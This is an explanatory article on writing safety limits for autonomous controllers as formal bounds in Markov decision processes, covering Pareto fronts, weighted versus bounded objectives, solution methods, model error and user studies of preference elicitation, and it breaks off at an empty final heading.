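# Safety Limits for AI Controllers: Writing Them as Formal Properties and Choosing the Trade-offs

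## What it means to write a safety requirement as a bound

An autonomous controller is a program that repeatedly decides what a machine does next, such as which way a delivery robot turns, when a car brakes, or whether an aircraft's warning sounds. Most controllers have conflicting goals. A delivery robot can avoid every collision by staying parked, for example, but then it makes no deliveries. Designers need to specify how much harm they will accept for how much performance, precisely enough that a computer can search for behaviour that complies and prove that it does. One way is to attach numbers to harm, average them over everything that might happen, and require the average to stay under a limit, called the bound. In the requirement "minimise expected travel time while expected risk stays below 0.5", the bound is 0.5.

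### A robot as a Markov decision process

Bounding an average requires a model to take the average over. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states a machine can be in, the actions open to it in each state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six squares, one of them the goal and one a hazard. Each square is a state. In one of them, the robot can try to move east or southeast. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.6, and the robot stays put with probability 0.4, perhaps because someone is in the way.

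The controller picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and the probabilities cover what it cannot control. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what the robot does, so one can calculate the probability of each possible run.

The modeller attaches numbers to states or actions, called rewards if they count something wanted and costs if they count something to be limited. If every step costs 1, the total cost of a run is the number of steps in it, and the expected total is the average of that number over all the ways the run could go. Let T be the expected number of steps the robot needs to leave its square if it keeps trying to move east. The first try takes one step, and with probability 0.4 the robot is back where it started, so T = 1 + 0.4T, which gives T = 1/0.6, or about 1.67 steps. A model of a whole building consists of many such equations that depend on one another.

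Harm can be measured the same way. If the robot gets a penalty of 1 each time it enters the hazard square, the expected total penalty is the average number of entries. One sample requirement in the 2021 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues limits this average to 1.5 over the first 20 steps. The limit can sensibly be above 1 because the robot can enter the square more than once.

People often want to limit the probability that something bad happens at all, and that probability can be written as an average. Suppose the robot scores 1 the first time it enters the hazard square and 0 at every other step. Each run then totals 1 if the robot ever enters the square and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of entering is p, the average total is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) uses this conversion. It adds to each state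 a record of whether the machine has already visited the target, because otherwise the states would not distinguish a first visit from a later one. A limit on the probability of a crash and a limit on average energy use can therefore go into the same calculation.

The conversion also shows why a bound such as "risk at most 0.5" means little unless the reader knows what the cost counts. If it counts only the first accident in a run, the bound allows a 50% chance of an accident. If it counts every accident, the bound also allows a policy under which one run in twenty has ten accidents and the rest have none.

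### Several limits on one policy

A multi-objective property bounds several expected totals at once, or requires the best value of some of them. A single policy must meet all of these requirements, so it is not enough to have one policy that is quick and another that is safe.

In an invented example, a robot carries medicines across a care home by one of two routes. The main corridor takes 4 minutes on average, and the robot bumps into somebody with probability 0.2. The service passage takes 10 minutes on average, and the probability of a bump is 0.02. The robot can also follow a randomised policy, which chooses the route by chance. If it tosses a fair coin before each trip, the average time is 7 minutes and the probability of a bump is 0.11.

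Forejt and colleagues distinguish three questions, which they call achievability, numerical and Pareto queries:

- **Achievability:** does any policy meet all the bounds? An average of at most 8 minutes with a bump probability of at most 0.1 is possible: the robot takes the main corridor on four trips in ten, which gives 7.6 minutes and 0.092. An average of at most 6 minutes with the same limit on bumps is not. To be that quick the robot must use the corridor on two trips in three, and the probability is then 0.14.
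- **Numerical:** what is the best value of one objective, given bounds on the others? If the chance of a bump may be at most 0.11, the shortest average time is 7 minutes, and the coin toss achieves it.
- **Pareto:** what are all the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse? That set is the Pareto front. Here it is the straight line between the two routes, from 4 minutes and 0.2 to 10 minutes and 0.02.

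PRISM, a widely used program for checking MDPs, accepts all three. Its manual page on the subject, PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, contains this numerical query:

`multi(R{"time"}min=?[ C ], R{"energy"}<=1.45 [ C ])`

R stands for an expected reward and C for the total accumulated over the whole run. "min=?" requests the smallest possible value, and "multi" means that both parts apply to the same policy. The query finds the lowest expected total time among all policies whose expected total energy use is at most 1.45. If a count of bumps replaces energy, the query becomes a safety requirement. Whoever builds the model chooses the unit for the 1.45.

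A yes from PRISM is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the type of query. If someone asks whether the probability of reaching an error state is below 0.01, with no other objective, the answer is yes only if the bound holds under every policy. For a multi-objective query, the answer by default is yes if at least one policy meets all the bounds. The first type suits a designer who has no say over the choices in the model, for instance because an attacker makes them. The second suits a designer who is about to install a controller, but a yes guarantees the bounds only for the policy PRISM found, and a robot that runs a different policy may violate them.

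### Where the method came from

Operations research, the mathematics of running organisations and networks, wrote requirements as bounds before AI safety research did. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. It reports savings of 14 million dollars in the model's first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. *20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996) explains that the system treats the wear and repair of roads as a chance process and minimises the agency's total cost while keeping the network at specified standards. Those standards are bounds that people had to choose. The textbook treatment is *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999). In a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), a single controller optimises one total while keeping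 the others within limits. Altman's examples of competing objectives are delay, lost traffic and throughput.

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware have also studied this problem through model checking, which tests automatically whether a model of a system meets a formal requirement. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) considers a server with two clients, each of whom wants every request answered. Raising the probability of this for one client may lower it for the other, and the paper gives an efficient method for deciding which pairs of probabilities some policy can reach. Later work added expected rewards such as time and energy. The technique is already used in practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and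 care homes. The robots' control software repeats the multi-objective calculation as the map of the building changes.

### Bounds, weights and the choice inside both

The older approach is to add the objectives into a single score. Each objective gets a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the computer optimises the weighted sum. A weight might make risk count twice as much as time, whereas a bound would require risk to be at most 0.11.

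A weighted penalty and a bound behave quite differently, as the care-home robot shows. Suppose each trip's score is its minutes plus twice its bumps, with lower scores being better. The main corridor scores 4 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.4 and the service passage 10 + 2 × 0.02 = 10.04, so the robot takes the corridor every time. The penalty has no effect on the route because it makes hitting a resident only as bad as a two-minute delay. The robot switches to the passage only when a bump counts for more than 33⅓ minutes (the 6 minutes saved divided by the 0.18 difference in probability), and then it takes the passage every time. At exactly 33⅓ minutes, every mixture of the routes ties, so no weight makes a coin toss between them the single best choice. Minimizing travel time under a bound of 0.11 does, because the coin toss is the fastest mixture that meets the bound.

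Changing a weight can also leave a controller's behavior unchanged, as in an example from Etessami and colleagues with three actions. The first reaches one target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the other. The second reaches only the other target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. It follows from these probabilities that the third action has the highest weighted total whenever the first target's weight is between 0.6 and 5 times the second's. Someone tuning that controller could therefore increase the weight eightfold and see no change. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point with a power plant, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

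Once a policy is below the limit, a numerical query does not reward making it safer. The best policy under a bound may also be randomised, which people will not always accept. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a doctor choosing between medicines at random, and they would rule out any reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and emptying the lake, however good its other outcomes. If the care home forbids randomisation, a limit of 0.11 forces the robot to use the service passage on every trip, and the average trip time rises from 7 minutes to 10. An average also suits some people better than others. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for late days with early ones, but a commuter who is fined for each late arrival cannot.

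The model does not determine the 0.11 or the 33⅓. A computer can throw out any policy that is worse on one count and no better on the other, such as dawdling in the main corridor, but it cannot rank the two routes, because one is quicker and the other is safer. Hayes and colleagues state formally that with several objectives, policies have only a partial order, and picking the best one takes further information about priorities. In the care home, that means knowing how bad it is to knock into a frail resident compared with bringing the medicine late, which data about corridors cannot settle.

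Hayes and colleagues think the usual way of working hides the choice. An engineer sets a penalty for floods and a reward for electricity, runs the program, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this puts the decision "where it does not belong: with the engineers", when for a reservoir it should be the government's. The complaint is fair, but it applies to bounds as well as weights, since an engineer can set a bound just as quietly. The more modest advantage of a bound is that people who aren't engineers can understand it and reject it. For example, the manager of a care home can read "about one trip in nine may end in a bump" and refuse to approve it.

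### Before, during or after the computation

A person can make the choice at three different moments, and Hayes and colleagues describe a version of each.

A person can choose the trade-off before the computation by stating a bound or a weight, and then gets back one policy. Entering 1.45 as the energy bound in a PRISM query is an example. This approach needs the least computing, but the person chooses without seeing the alternatives and may never learn that a bound of 1.5 would have halved the time.

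Choosing after the computation avoids that. The computer first works out the front, or a useful part of it, and people then pick from outcomes they can see. Hayes and colleagues recommend this for the reservoir, where farmers, lakeside residents and power companies want different things and a council or government has to reach a collective decision. People looking at the results can also notice that an objective was badly defined. In a hypothetical example from Hayes and colleagues, a traffic controller treats a city's pollution as one number. A map of the results then shows high levels around a school, so the designers split the objective in two. But a front can contain far more policies than anyone could compare.

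The remaining option is for the person to choose during the computation. The system shows a few candidate solutions, the person ranks them, and the system uses the rankings to guide the rest of the search. This suits objectives that people recognise more easily than they can quantify. A traveller can usually put a figure on cost and time, but may only find out how much comfort matters when offered a cheap route with two changes of train.

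## A search-and-rescue robot: computing every available trade-off

The care-home robot had only two routes, so its Pareto front took a few lines of arithmetic. Most maps allow too many policies to list, so a program has to find the front. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen et al., 2021) uses an example that is still small enough to check by hand. A search-and-rescue robot has to cross a grid on which some squares are on fire. Its two objectives are to travel a short distance and to pass through few fire zones. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise, the robot stays where it is.

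"Distance" here means the number of attempted moves, because the model adds 1 for every attempt, including failures. Advancing one square therefore takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts on average. Of the three routes that matter, Route A is the shortest and crosses the most fire. Route B has an expected distance of 6.66 and meets 1.12 fire zones on average. Route C goes around the fire, but its expected distance is 8.89. The distances for B and C are consistent with routes of six and eight squares.

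### The price of avoiding a fire zone

Chen and colleagues try two pairs of weights on this map. With equal weights, B scores 0.5 × 6.66 + 0.5 × 1.12 = 3.89 and C scores 4.45. Lower is better, so the robot takes B. With a weight of 0.2 on distance and 0.8 on fire, B scores 2.23 and C scores 1.78, so the robot takes C.

The robot switches routes when their weighted totals are equal. If w is the weight on distance and 1 − w the weight on fire, this happens when 6.66w + 1.12(1 − w) = 8.89w, which gives w = 1.12/3.35, or about one third. Lowering the weight on distance from 0.35 to 0.32 therefore sends the robot around the fire.

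Going from B to C adds 2.23 blocks to the average trip and removes 1.12 fire zones, so the robot travels 2.23/1.12, or about two, extra blocks for each fire zone it avoids. This ratio is the slope of the Pareto front between B and C. It is also the Lagrange multiplier for a bound on fire zones, which means that loosening the bound by one unit would save about two blocks. The ratio of the two weights at the tipping point is the same, since a weight of two thirds on fire and one third on distance treats one fire zone as being as bad as two blocks. The 33⅓ minutes per bump in the care home was a ratio of the same kind.

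Going from A to B adds less distance for each fire zone avoided than later reductions in fire do. With equal weights, a fire zone counts as much as one block and B ranks above A, so going from A to B adds at most one block for each fire zone avoided. In every MDP, as a limit gets stricter, tightening it by the same amount again worsens the other objective by at least as much as before.

Stating the trade-off as a rate helps whoever has to approve the limit, because "at most 0.5 fire zones" is hard to judge alone. It is easier to judge whether sparing the robot one fire zone is worth a delay of two blocks, although the answer still depends on how well the robot withstands heat and how long the people waiting for it can hold out. Many people could give only a rough range for the delay they would accept. Chen and colleagues designed their method for that case and tried it with human participants.

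### A limit of 0.5 fire zones

Now suppose the robot must minimise expected distance while keeping the expected number of fire zones at or below 0.5. Route B exceeds the limit and route C is well within it. The best policy mixes the two, taking B with probability p and C otherwise. The robot then meets 1.12p fire zones on average, so p can be as high as 0.5/1.12, or about 45%. The expected distance is 0.45 × 6.66 + 0.55 × 8.89, or about 7.89 blocks.

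The table gives the best result for several limits, with and without permission to choose the route by chance.

| Limit on expected fire zones | Share of missions on route B | Expected distance | Expected distance if the robot must fix one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 8.39 | 8.89 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 7.89 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 89% | 6.90 | 8.89 |
| 1.12 | 100% | 6.66 | 6.66 |

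The risk of 0.5 is an average over many missions. On 55% of missions the robot meets no fire, and on the other 45% it takes route B, where it meets an average of 1.12 fire zones, more than twice the limit. A fleet manager who replaces burnt robots out of an annual budget may care about the overall average, but a firefighter walking beside one robot would want to know which route it is taking. The 1.12 is also an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst runs on route B are, which is the problem of tail risk.

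If the robot has to fix one route in advance, only C remains, and the average trip is one block longer than with the mixture. The limit also gives much coarser control, as the last column of the table shows. Raising it from 0 to 1 never changes the robot's behavior, but raising it from 1 to 1.12 shortens the trip by more than two blocks.

A ban on randomised policies also needs careful wording. Suppose the robot attempts the first move of route C and switches to route B if that move fails. This policy makes no random choices, but the robot still takes B on one mission in ten, because the first move fails by chance that often. It averages 0.11 fire zones and 8.67 blocks, a point on the line between B and C. Anyone who objects to randomised policies because they treat identical emergencies differently has the same reason to object to this one.

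### Computing the answer with a linear program

With three routes, arithmetic is enough. For a larger MDP, there are two standard methods. The older one is to solve a linear program, which means finding the unknowns that make one total as small or as large as possible, subject to equations and limits that only add the unknowns or multiply them by fixed numbers. Ordinary software solves such problems with many thousands of unknowns.

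The problem stays linear if the unknowns are the expected number of times the machine takes each action in each state. An expected total is then the sum of each action's cost times the expected number of times the machine takes it. Using the policy's action probabilities as the unknowns would make the problem nonlinear, because a run passes through many states and its probability is a product of many of these unknowns.

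*Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) gives a short example in which a machine must do two jobs, one after the other. A fast attempt takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy and fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine has to try again. A slow attempt takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and never fails. The aim is to finish both jobs in the shortest expected time while keeping expected energy use at or below 30.

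Let F1 and S1 be the expected numbers of fast and slow attempts at the first job, and F2 and S2 the same for the second. The linear program is:

- **First job:** F1 + S1 = 1 + 0.1 × F1
- **Second job:** F2 + S2 = 0.9 × F1 + S1 + 0.1 × F2
- **Energy:** 20 × (F1 + F2) + 10 × (S1 + S2) ≤ 30
- **Time, to minimise:** F1 + F2 + 3 × (S1 + S2)

None of the unknowns may be negative. The first two lines set the number of attempts at each job equal to the number of times the robot faces it. The robot faces the first job once at the start and again after each failed fast attempt at it. It faces the second job after any success at the first and again after each failed fast attempt at the second. A map of a building needs one such equation for every state.

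The solution is F1 = 10/11, S1 = 2/11, F2 = 0 and S2 = 1. Energy use is exactly 30, and the expected time is 49/11, or about 4.45. Dividing the attempts of each kind by all the attempts in that state gives the policy. For fast attempts at the first job, this is (10/11)/(12/11) = 5/6. The machine should try the first job fast with probability 5/6 and slowly with probability 1/6, and always do the second job slowly.

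Doing both jobs slowly would use 20 units of energy and take 6 units of time. The 10 extra units of energy therefore save about 1.55 units of time, so each unit added to the energy bound saves about 0.155 units of time. Software for linear programs usually reports this rate for each bound along with the solution, so a designer doesn't have to calculate it separately.

The full method has one more equation, which requires the run to end with probability 1. In the two-job example every policy eventually finishes, so the equation makes no difference. It's essential on the rescue map because a robot that never sets out meets no fire and attempts no moves, so staying put would be the best policy if the robot weren't required to arrive.

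The 2011 method by Forejt and colleagues also checks for infinite totals at the start and excludes them. Suppose the rescue robot scores a point for each room it scans, and the requirement is a 99% chance of reaching its destination and an average of at least a million scans. A policy could meet this by going to the destination almost every time and, with some tiny probability, circling between two rooms forever. Those endless runs make the average infinite, however rare they are. Without the check, the program would report that the requirement is achievable, and the designer would not find out that the model was faulty.

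As a larger test, the 2011 paper designs a power manager for an IBM disk drive. The program minimises expected power use while limiting the average length of the request queue and the expected number of lost requests. The results form a surface on which shorter queues and fewer losses require more power.

### Closing in on the front with weighted sums

The second method, from the 2012 paper by Forejt and colleagues, replaces one large linear program with a series of simpler problems. Each problem is to find the best policy for a single set of weights.

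The program solves each of these problems by value iteration. It starts with a guess of zero for the total score still to come from each state, then improves the guesses by passing through the states repeatedly. For each action in a state, it adds the action's score to the average of the current guesses for the states that the action might lead to, and it keeps the best result. For a square one move away from the rescue robot's destination, counting only distance, the guess becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1, then 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, then 1.11, then 1.111, and it settles at 1/0.9. In the 2012 experiments, the program stopped once a full pass changed no guess by more than a millionth. It also records the best action in each state and calculates what those actions give on each objective separately. For each choice of weights, the program returns one policy with its expected distance and its expected number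 of fire zones.

Weighted sums don't miss any part of the front, because the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is also achievable. The set is convex because the robot can choose at random between any two policies, as it did with routes B and C. For an MDP, the set has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and each corner is the outcome of a policy that makes no random choices.

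A set of this shape is convex, meaning it has no dents, so every corner of the front is the best point for some choice of weights. Once the program has found the corners, choosing at random between the policies at neighboring corners gives the points on the sides. Each weighted sum also shows which points are impossible. If the lowest score under certain weights is 2.97, the points with that score form a line, and no policy can reach the lower-scoring side of it.

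On the rescue map the search would run like this:

1. The program puts all the weight on distance and finds route A, then puts all of it on fire and finds route C.
2. It tries the weights at which A and C tie. Route B beats both of them, so B is a new corner.
3. It tries the weights at which B and C tie, about one third on distance and two thirds on fire. The best score is 2.97, which B and C already have. Nothing lies beyond the line between them, and that side of the front is complete.
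4. It does the same for A and B, and stops.

Step 3 proves a bound that holds for every policy the robot could follow. Dividing the scores by the weight on distance shows that the average distance plus 1.99 times the average number of fire zones is always at least 8.89. If the fire zones may average at most 0.5, the distance must therefore average at least 7.89. The mixture of B and C achieves that figure, so no policy can average a shorter distance under the same limit. The inequality can also show that a request is impossible. For example, a policy that averaged at most 7.5 blocks and at most 0.5 fire zones would have a total of at most 7.5 + 1.99 × 0.5, or 8.50. This is below 8.89, so the program can reject the request without searching further.

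On bigger models the program keeps two approximations, one containing only outcomes shown to be achievable and one leaving out only outcomes shown to be impossible. The true front lies between them, and the user decides how small the gap must be before the program stops. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, trace the idea to "sandwich algorithms" in other kinds of optimisation.

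The linear program's policy gives a probability for each action in each state, so the robot may choose at random many times during a run. The 2012 method makes one random choice at the start, and the robot then follows a single ordinary policy to the end. Both methods give the same averages, but the second seems preferable for a rescue team because the operator can see before departure whether the robot is heading into the fire.

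Banning randomised policies also removes convexity. Suppose the map had a fourth route with an expected distance of 8 and 0.5 fire zones. At the tipping point it scores 8 + 1.99 × 0.5, or about 9, which is worse than the 8.89 of B and C. Under any other weights, B or C beats it by more, so no weighted sum will select it. This does no harm if the robot may choose between routes at random, because the mixture of B and C meets the same limit in 7.89 blocks. But if the robot must commit to one route, the fourth is the best that meets the limit, almost a block shorter than C, and a search by weighted sums alone would miss it.

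### How large a model the methods can handle

In 2012, Forejt and colleagues reported that the new method was up to about 150 times faster than the linear program and could handle models about 20 times bigger. For a model of three computers that must agree on a value, with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and the new method took less than one. At 181,129 states, the linear program ran out of memory. The largest model the new method solved, a scheduler that trades completion time against energy, had about 2.5 million states and took a little over an hour on a desktop computer of the time.

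In theory, the front of an MDP can have too many corners for the search to finish in practice. On the test models, the program never needed more than 11 points to draw a front with two objectives, though it needed about 60 with three. The new method can also handle limits that apply only to a fixed number of initial steps, such as a limit on energy use over the first 100 steps. Such limits are impractical for the linear program.

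By 2020 the model checkers PRISM and Storm both offered the two methods. Quatmann and Katoen note that linear programming has the better theoretical guarantee, since its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but that methods based on repeated improvement are often faster in practice. They extended the 2012 method to long-run averages. An expected total suits a robot that completes a mission, but for a machine that never finishes, such as a pump, the total keeps growing, so it makes more sense to limit the average per hour.

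Two and a half million states is less than it may seem, because each added detail multiplies the number. A model with 100 squares, 50 battery levels and ten doors that can each be open or shut has 100 × 50 × 1,024 states, or more than five million. Designers therefore leave details out, and what they leave out affects how much anyone can trust the result.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee "at most 0.5 fire zones on average" is a theorem about the MDP. It carries over to the robot only if the map, the fire squares and the 0.9 are right. Suppose the fire spreads beyond the squares marked on the map, so that route B now crosses two fire zones on average. The robot still takes B on 45% of its missions and now meets 0.89 fire zones on average, almost 80% over the limit, even though the calculation contains no mistake.

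Wrong probabilities can do the same damage less visibly. The controller for the two-job machine relies on fast attempts failing one time in ten. If the true figure is four in ten, the same policy makes an average of 1.25 fast attempts and 0.25 slow ones at the first job, using 27.5 units of energy. The second job takes another 10, which brings the total to 37.5, a quarter above the limit of 30. The designer could not have seen this from the program's output.

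A designer who knew the true figure could have met the limit by trying the first job fast with probability 5/9 instead of 5/6, which would have raised the expected time from 4.45 to 5.43. Forejt and colleagues plot the shortest achievable time for failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. Making such a plot takes little effort, and designers can use it to check how much an error in the probability matters. The curves here are not close together, so an error does matter.

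Often nobody knows the exact probability, only a plausible range. An interval MDP gives each probability as a range, and the controller has to meet its bound for every value in that range. If the two-job machine's fast attempts fail with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the policy that uses 5/9 is safe throughout, because more failures always mean more energy. But if the true probability is 0.1, this policy uses only 26.5 units of energy and takes 5 units of time, when 4.45 was possible. Somebody has to decide how wide the range should be, and that decision trades speed against safety just as the choice of bound does. Earlier work cited by Quatmann and Katoen shows that interval models can also have several objectives at once.

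Two papers show ways to obtain these ranges. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2022) uses samples of the disturbances that push a machine off course, such as gusts of wind, without assuming that they follow the usual bell curve. It builds an interval MDP and solves it with an extended version of PRISM. The resulting guarantee is itself probabilistic, because any set of samples may be unrepresentative. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) deals with unknowns that are fixed facts about the machine rather than matters of chance, such as the weight of a drone's load when the designer doesn't know it. This method also produces an interval MDP.

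A designer can also make a harsher assumption and treat the unpredictable part of the world as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome, which turns the MDP into a game. This protects against surprises for which nobody has data, but the robot will take some very long detours to avoid any door that might close.

Frequent recalculation, which the office and care-home robots already use, helps with changes that a robot can observe. A rescue robot that could see the fire spreading would recompute its mixture of routes. None of these remedies covers a hazard that nobody put in the model. If the map omits a staircase, the robot calculates zero falls under every policy, so every policy satisfies a limit on falls even though a real robot could fall when it reaches the stairs.

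## Asking people for their trade-offs: a robot study with 100 participants

Few people could say whether keeping the rescue robot out of a fire zone is worth 1.9 or 2.1 extra blocks of travel, but the robot takes a different route in each case. Preference elicitation means finding out which trade-off people want, by asking them or by watching what they choose. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced the rescue robot, presents a method that turns imprecise answers into a range of weights and computes a controller to suit that range. The researchers tried it on 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

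### Four ways of asking

Each participant saw a grid map that a robot had to cross. It had three objectives: to travel a short distance, to meet little risk and to collect many packages. The researchers asked about the trade-off in four ways:

- Participants typed a percentage for each objective, with the three adding up to 100.
- They rated the importance of each objective on a fixed scale, known as a Likert scale.
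- They compared the objectives by name, two at a time.
- They compared routes, two at a time. Each route was the best one for a single objective, so the choice might be between the shortest route and the safest.

Each way of asking produces a set of weights, and the sets may disagree, partly because the meaning of a weight depends on the units. Equal weights on the rescue map make a fire zone as bad as one block of travel, but if the model counted metres, they would make it as bad as one metre. Someone who types 50% for each probably means only that both matter.

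When participants compare objectives by name, they rank them but don't say how much more one matters than another. Suppose a participant puts risk above distance and distance above packages. A standard calculation gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 if each preference is taken to mean "twice as important", and 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 if it is taken to mean "three times as important". The participant's answers don't show which weights are right. Comparing routes does bring in amounts, but the answers then depend on the map, since someone may pick the safest route only because it is barely longer.

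The researchers combined the four sets into a range for each objective. If a participant's four weights on risk were 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, the natural range would be 0.4 to 0.6. A range could also cover several people's answers, but that raises other problems.

### From a range of weights to limits

Suppose the weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight on fire between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the two weights must add up to 1, distance can get at most 0.5 and fire at most 0.8. The ends of this narrower range are the two pairs of weights already tried on the rescue map, which select routes B and C. The method takes the lowest and highest value of each objective at these ends as its limits, which gives an expected distance between 6.66 and 8.89 and an expected number of fire zones between 0 and 1.12.

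With two objectives, checking the ends is enough, because shifting weight from one objective to the other moves the best outcome steadily along the Pareto front. With three objectives, as in the user study, it can fail. Take an invented map with four routes and a person whose weights could be anything:

| Route | Fire zones | Extra blocks | Packages missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
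| Shortest | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Most packages | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Compromise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With equal weights, the compromise is easily the best route. But each corner of the range puts all the weight on a single objective, so the method evaluates only the other three routes. It sets the limit at one fire zone, which rules out the compromise that a person with balanced priorities would want.

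### Leaving several routes open

Once it has the limits, the method lists the actions the robot may take in each state instead of picking a single policy. The robot may follow any policy that keeps to these lists, so every such policy has to stay within the limits. Among the lists that achieve this, the method looks for those that forbid the fewest actions.

The calculation is a mixed-integer program, meaning a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action in each state has an unknown that is 1 if the robot may take the action and 0 if it may not. Other unknowns stand for the lowest and highest expected total of each objective from each state onwards. The highest totals have to satisfy this condition for every action:

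`highest(state) ≥ cost(action) + average highest(next state) − 1000 × (1 − allowed(action))`

If the robot is allowed to take the action, the last term is zero and the condition applies. If not, the last term subtracts 1,000, so the condition holds automatically. The lowest totals follow the same rule in reverse. At the starting square, the highest expected distance may not exceed 8.89 and the lowest may not fall below 6.66. The fire zones have limits of the same kind.

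For the rescue map, the program has 15 yes-or-no unknowns and takes less than a second. Its answer keeps both B and C as options, so if the robot finds one blocked, it can take the other without recalculating.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee. The robot may now meet up to 1.12 fire zones on average, as on route B, even though the person's answers could also mean they want to avoid every fire. The less sure people are, the more freedom the robot gets. That seems fine for a choice between a quick delivery and a full load, but when one of the objectives involves harm to people, it would be more cautious to use the strict end of the range until the person decides.

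The researchers timed the program on a laptop, with a narrow and a wide range of weights for each model:

| Model | States | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone surveillance | 113,901 | 15.3 seconds | 43.8 seconds |
| Task scheduling | 57,086 | 132.5 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Team formation, small | 1,847 | 1.9 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Team formation, larger | 12,475 | no answer in an hour | no answer in an hour |

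The number of states is evidently a poor predictor of the time needed. The paper's introduction mentions more than a million states, but the largest model in its results is the drone's. In that model, the drone had a choice of actions in only one state under the narrow range and in 5,996 states under the wide range.

### What the participants chose

The researchers computed plans for each participant on three maps. On each map, the participant first saw two plans side by side, one that fitted their answers and an arbitrary one that did not. The researchers told the participant that both plans came from their answers. Participants chose the fitted plan about 63% of the time (71% on one map, and 59% and 60% on the others). They also rated the fitted plans as more accurate and more satisfying.

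The result is unlikely to be due to luck. The significance test treats the 300 choices as independent, although each person made three. But even with only 100 independent choices, coin tosses would give 63 out of 100 only about once in a hundred tries. The effect is modest, though. More than a third of the choices went to a plan that conflicted with the person's own answers. If some participants always recognised the plan that fitted them and everyone else guessed, only about 27% recognised it.

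The result also does not show that the weights captured anyone's personal trade-off. Nearly everybody would reject a plan that wanders through danger and collects few packages, so participants might have preferred the fitted plans even if the researchers had mixed up their answers. Comparing each participant's plan with one made for somebody else, or with one that used equal weights, would have tested this better. The results also don't show which of the four ways of asking works best, because the researchers pooled the four.

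Participants then compared a single route with a plan that showed several allowed routes. They found the plan with several routes more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but they did not like it significantly better (the test statistic implies about 51%). The 56% is weak evidence, since 56 out of 100 would be well within the range of chance. The researchers suggest that some people prefer a simpler plan because it is easier to understand.

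The study took place entirely on a screen, and participants bore none of the risk they accepted. This may affect people's choices even when little is at stake. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), 103 participants chose between a route that always took five minutes and one that took between two and seven. They chose once by travelling the routes and once in an online questionnaire, and the setting significantly influenced their choices.

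### Spoken wishes

Percentages and rating scales require people to think like engineers, and researchers have since tried letting them state their preferences in ordinary language. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model describes what the robot's camera sees. A language model then turns a person's wish into a written rule, and a second language model turns the rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from objects and distance from people. The robot's policy takes these weights as an input, so its behaviour changes without new training. Preferences cannot override collision avoidance, and the language model that writes the rules is instructed not to add any that conflict with it.

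In the user study, 24 participants looked at pictures of rooms, described how they would want a robot to move there, and rated the rules that two language models produced from their descriptions. They found the rules easy to interpret, with average ratings of 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7. But they never saw a robot act on the weights, so the ratings show only that the rules were easy to understand.

In a separate test, the researchers set the correct weights for 27 scenes by hand and measured how far off four language models' weights were. The best model was off by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44. On distance from people, the worst model was off by 0.81, which is close to the opposite of what the person wanted. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

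The researchers also ran the system on a real robot. When they set it to stay as far from people as possible, the average gap grew from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home and from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office. People therefore can't tell from a high weight on distance how many metres the robot will leave.

A wish that includes a number avoids this problem. For *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) built a voice system for a packing robot that recognises a fixed set of phrases. The phrase "3 cm from the fragile object" always produces a gap of 3 centimetres. In a study with 12 participants, the system's results on two of three kinds of task were comparable to those of a human expert steering the robot remotely, although more participants considered the expert reliable. However, the system handles only the kinds of instruction its designers foresaw.

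### Comparing movements

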